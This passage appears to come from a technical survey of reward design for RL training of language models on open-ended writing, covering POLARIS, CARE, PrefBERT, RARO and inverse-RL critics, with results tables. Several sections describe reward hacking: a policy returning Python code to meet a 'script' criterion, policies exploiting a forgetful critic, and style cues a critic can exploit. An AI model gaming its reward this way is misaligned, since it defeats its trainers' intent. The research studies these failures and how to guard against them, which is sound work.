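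The reference was useful for more than its wording. SFT on the same references had a win rate of only 43.1% on ParaRev. A model trained for word overlap raised its overlap score from 56.4% to 77.2%, but its revisions lost most comparisons with the untrained model's. DRO raised the overlap score only to 61.7%.

DRO therefore reduces dilution and removes one known kind of collapse, and ablations support both claims. It still compares each output with only one acceptable answer, and a flawed chain of thought can earn a high reward by making that answer more probable for the wrong reason. Because R3 uses probabilities rather than their logarithms, it can exaggerate whatever most authors do, which a log score would not.

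### Human stories under a judge

When the judge ranks a group of outputs, human text can be added to the group during training. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,388 stories from 100 anthologies, and had Gemini 3 Flash write a prompt for each story. The policy trains directly on the stories' words, so they aren't strictly withheld texts.

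Gemini 3 Flash also judges the rollouts. It gives points for six qualities, such as character depth and voice, and subtracts points for ten faults, such as generic language and confusing point of view. It can also add a small bonus or subtract a small penalty for anything else. A story that earns 75 points for quality, loses 25 for faults, and receives a bonus of 4 and a penalty of 2 scores 52 out of a possible 108, or 0.48. The final reward includes further penalties for repetition and missing the requested length.

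Rajendhran and colleagues had already added overwrought language to the rubric's list of faults, because models they optimised for the positive qualities wrote purple prose.

For each prompt, the policy writes five stories and the program adds the human one. The judge scores all six by the same rules. The human story's advantage is

$$A^*=\alpha\,\frac{r^*-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

where $r^*$ is its reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the five rollouts' rewards. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 steps. If the rollouts average 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the human story scores 0.65, its advantage is 0.4 × 4, or 1.6. The update makes the words of the human story more likely, much as SFT would, but only to the extent that the judge prefers it to the rollouts. If the judge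 gave it a below-average score, the update would push the policy away from it.

The human story doesn't affect the rollouts' advantages, because the program leaves it out of the mean. This differs from the triviality-corrected reward, where a good real text lowers every rollout's advantage. The human story's influence grows as the rollouts' scores get closer together. In the example, its advantage would be 8 if the standard deviation of those scores fell to 0.01. Rajendhran and colleagues wanted the human story to have a steady influence because rollouts in creative writing tend to get similar scores late in training.

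They repeated the training without human stories, using six rollouts per group so that the group size stayed the same.

| Training | Story Quality, all lengths | Story Quality, 8,000–12,000 words | EQ-Bench Longform | LongBench-Write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 | −11.8 | 42.6 | 67.1 |
| SFT on the human stories | −60.6 | −71.2 | 26.0 | 37.5 |
| Judge only | 49.7 | 37.7 | 58.2 | 82.1 |
| Judge and human stories | 52.1 | 44.1 | 59.8 | 81.2 |

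Story Quality is the rubric used in training, but GPT-5.4 applied it in these tests. GPT-5.4 also applied EQ-Bench Longform, a related rubric, while Gemini 3.1 Pro judged LongBench-Write. Training with the judge alone raised the overall Story Quality score by 31.2 points, compared with 33.6 points when the human stories were included. The version trained without the human stories did slightly better on LongBench-Write.

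The largest loss, 6.4 points, was on requests for 8,000 to 12,000 words, although no training story was longer than 4,000 words. The loss may reflect a real benefit, but the estimate comes from 30 prompts and one training run of each version. On requests for 6,000 to 8,000 words, the two versions differed by 0.1 points.

The human evaluation doesn't show whether adding human stories improved on the judge alone, because the two annotators did not compare the final model with the judge-only version. They preferred the final model to the untrained one in 67.5% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win, and rated it about level with a Qwen model three times its size. They also commented on heavy, jargon-filled language and contradictory details, so adding human stories did not prevent these problems.

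Training directly on the stories also led to memorisation. When given the exact reasoning from training and the opening of a story, the model reproduced the next 2,048 tokens word for word in 6% to 7% of tests. It did not copy long passages when given only the prompt. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the reasoning for each human story, so POLARIS trains on both human and model-written text.

### Comparing the best rollout with an anchor

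A fixed rubric can fail when a model exploits it in a way nobody foresaw. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) revises the rubric during training by comparing the highest-scoring rollout with an anchor, a good answer to the same prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote the anchors after reading both the prompt and the rubric. Two other models checked them, and people approved 199 of 200 sampled anchors.

The comparison can lead to two kinds of change. If the rollout meets a criterion only by exploiting its wording, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a new one to rule out the exploit. For example, a user asked for a sports broadcast script, but a criterion required only that the response be a script, and the policy returned Python code. The anchor was a broadcast script, which made the mistake obvious, and the judge added a criterion requiring a sports broadcast and excluding programming scripts.

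If the judge finds no exploit, it looks for the most important difference in quality and turns it into a criterion. For example, a broad request for specific studies might become a requirement for at least two named studies. The rollout can also be better than the anchor in some respect, so the anchor doesn't set an upper limit on quality.

Criteria against exploits have a veto:

$$r_{\text{veto}}=r\prod_{j\in V}c_j$$

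where $r$ is the ordinary rubric score, $V$ the set of veto criteria, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. A response that meets nine of ten criteria would normally earn 0.9. If the one it fails is a veto criterion, it earns zero. Rubric dropout and similar defences change how the score uses existing criteria, whereas CARE can add one that was missing.

Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model and used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. They also tested the two kinds of revision separately. The FollowBench figures are the average share of constraints met.

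| Training | Arena-Hard 2.0 | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 74.8 | 56.8 |
| SFT on the anchors | 1.3 | 82.2 | 74.4 |
| Fixed rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 | 71.0 |
| Exploit repairs, no anchor | 4.4 | 77.4 | 68.5 |
| Exploit repairs, with anchor | 5.3 | 82.9 | 74.6 |
| Quality criteria only | 9.3 | 81.1 | 75.4 |
| Full CARE | 10.7 | 83.9 | 77.3 |

Without an anchor, trying to repair exploits produced a worse policy on InfoBench and FollowBench than using a fixed rubric. A separate audit suggests this was because the judge's decisions about exploits were less reliable without the anchor. Two strong models both agreed with those decisions in 95.2% of cases when the judge had the anchor and 65.3% when it did not. People checking 200 cases agreed with the judge 99.1% of the time when it had the anchor and 67.1% when it did not. Replacing the veto with ordinary averaging lowered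 the InfoBench score from 82.9 to 80.8.

With a fixed rubric, the policy's win rate against the GPT-4.1 anchors peaked around step 100 and then declined. With CARE, the average win rate over three training runs rose from 24% at step 100 to 45% at step 300. In a separate evaluation, CARE's win rate against a Qwen model that wasn't used in training also kept rising, so the improvement wasn't limited to comparisons with the anchors.

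CARE thus reduces the risk of omitting an important criterion, but the judge can still make mistakes, and the veto makes a mistaken new criterion more harmful. Each training step also took 41% longer than with a fixed rubric. The ablation supports giving a judge a good answer for comparison, but all the anchors came from GPT-4.1, so it provides no evidence about human text. The researchers removed the anchor only from the exploit repairs and did not test the full method without it.

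### A scorer trained to compare answers

*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) describes PrefBERT, a smaller alternative to a language-model judge. Like a grader with privileged information, PrefBERT reads a response alongside a reference answer, but it outputs only a quality score, which serves as the reward in GRPO. Training on responses with quality ratings lets it learn that two differently worded answers are equally good, which addresses the main weakness of word overlap.

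Policies trained with PrefBERT did better in human evaluations than policies trained with word overlap or BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare word meanings. All three rewards use a reference, so the result supports using a learned comparison but doesn't show how much the reference itself helps. PrefBERT stays fixed while the policy trains, so the policy may learn to produce responses that PrefBERT overrates.

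### A critic that keeps learning

RARO addresses that problem by training its critic, which tries to tell the expert's answer from the policy's, together with the policy. Cai and colleagues derive the approach from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. If $\tau_c$ and $\tau_p$ are the rewards for a tie, the two rewards are

$$R_{\text{critic}}=\mathbb{I}[\text{picks expert}]+\tau_c\,\mathbb{I}[\text{tie}],\qquad R_{\text{policy}}=\mathbb{I}[\text{picks policy}]+\tau_p\,\mathbb{I}[\text{tie}]$$

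On mathematics problems they set $\tau_c$ to 0.55, so a critic earns more on average by declaring a tie when its chance of picking the expert's answer is 52%, and by choosing when that chance is 60%. With $\tau_p$ at 0.6, a policy whose answers win 10% of the time and tie 70% of the time earns an average reward of 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.52. Ties give the policy a steady reward once its answers are hard to tell from the expert's.

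For poetry, Cai and colleagues used about 40,000 human-written poems from the Poetry Foundation, whereas the expert answers for the number puzzles came from GPT-5. GPT-5 wrote the prompts for the poems and scored the poems that the model generated. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with DeepMath accuracy for comparison.

| Training | DeepMath accuracy | Poem score, out of 100 | Beats the expert's poem |
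|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 54.0 | 1.2% |
| SFT | 42.3% | 65.4 | 5.9% |
| Likelihood reward | 49.3% | 55.4 | 3.9% |
| RARO | 57.5% | 77.3 | 25.0% |
| Program that checks answers | 66.2% | – | – |

The likelihood reward barely improved the poems, but this was not a strong test of it. Cai and colleagues tried two versions and reported the better one. The log-likelihood version multiplied the total by 0.1 and then raised any result below −1 to −1. A 100-token poem with a perplexity of 10 has a log-likelihood of about −230, so its reward would be −1 whatever reasoning the policy produced. With the same reward for every rollout, GRPO would learn nothing. The version based on inverse perplexity could still distinguish between rollouts, so the poetry comparison tests only that version.

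Three ablations of RARO each lowered its accuracy on mathematics. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 41.3% on DeepMath with the full method, but 36.9% when the critic saw one answer at a time, 35.9% when the critic gave no reasoning, and 38.6% when it couldn't declare a tie. The first of these results supports showing the critic the expert's answer alongside the model's.

The largest drop, to 35.4%, came from removing the replay buffer, a store of old answers on which the critic keeps training. Without it, the policy cycled through tricks that the critic had learned to detect and then forgotten. The critic eventually judged every comparison a tie, and learning stopped. A critic that learns can therefore still be exploited if it forgets earlier tricks. Even with the buffer, rewards oscillated during the poetry runs, though the validation score rose overall. Cai and colleagues did not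 repeat the ablations on poetry.

### Expert style and expert quality

The critic has to identify the expert's answer, and other differences may be easier to detect than quality. If human poems in the dataset rarely use a certain rhyme scheme and the policy often does, the critic can succeed by checking the rhymes. The policy would then learn to avoid that scheme without writing better poems. GPT-5 might also miss the difference, and the evaluation had no human readers who could catch it.

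Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same objection to critics that treat all expert reasoning as good and all policy reasoning as bad. They change the training examples so that style no longer reveals the right label. The good examples include expert solutions, as well as policy solutions that reach the expert's final answer. The bad examples include policy solutions that reach a different answer and expert solutions with errors inserted.

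If an expert solution concludes that seven apples remain, a policy solution that also reaches seven counts as good even if its style is different, but a copy of the expert's solution with a faulty subtraction counts as bad. A critic that recognises only the expert's style would get both wrong.

On three sets of questions with known answers and three policy models, the best version of this method beat SFT in seven of nine comparisons. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics problems, accuracy was 85.8%, compared with 70.1% after SFT. A version that scored every token reached only 38.4% in the same test, so the results depend heavily on where the critic gives its scores. The comparison with SFT changes the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the altered examples contributed.

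Part of the remedy could work for stories. A developer could insert a contradiction into a human-written chapter, or have a character know something too early, and train the critic to rate the altered copy as worse. Finding policy-written chapters to label as good is harder, because a chapter has no final answer to match. People or another judge would have to choose them, which would bring their preferences back into the reward.
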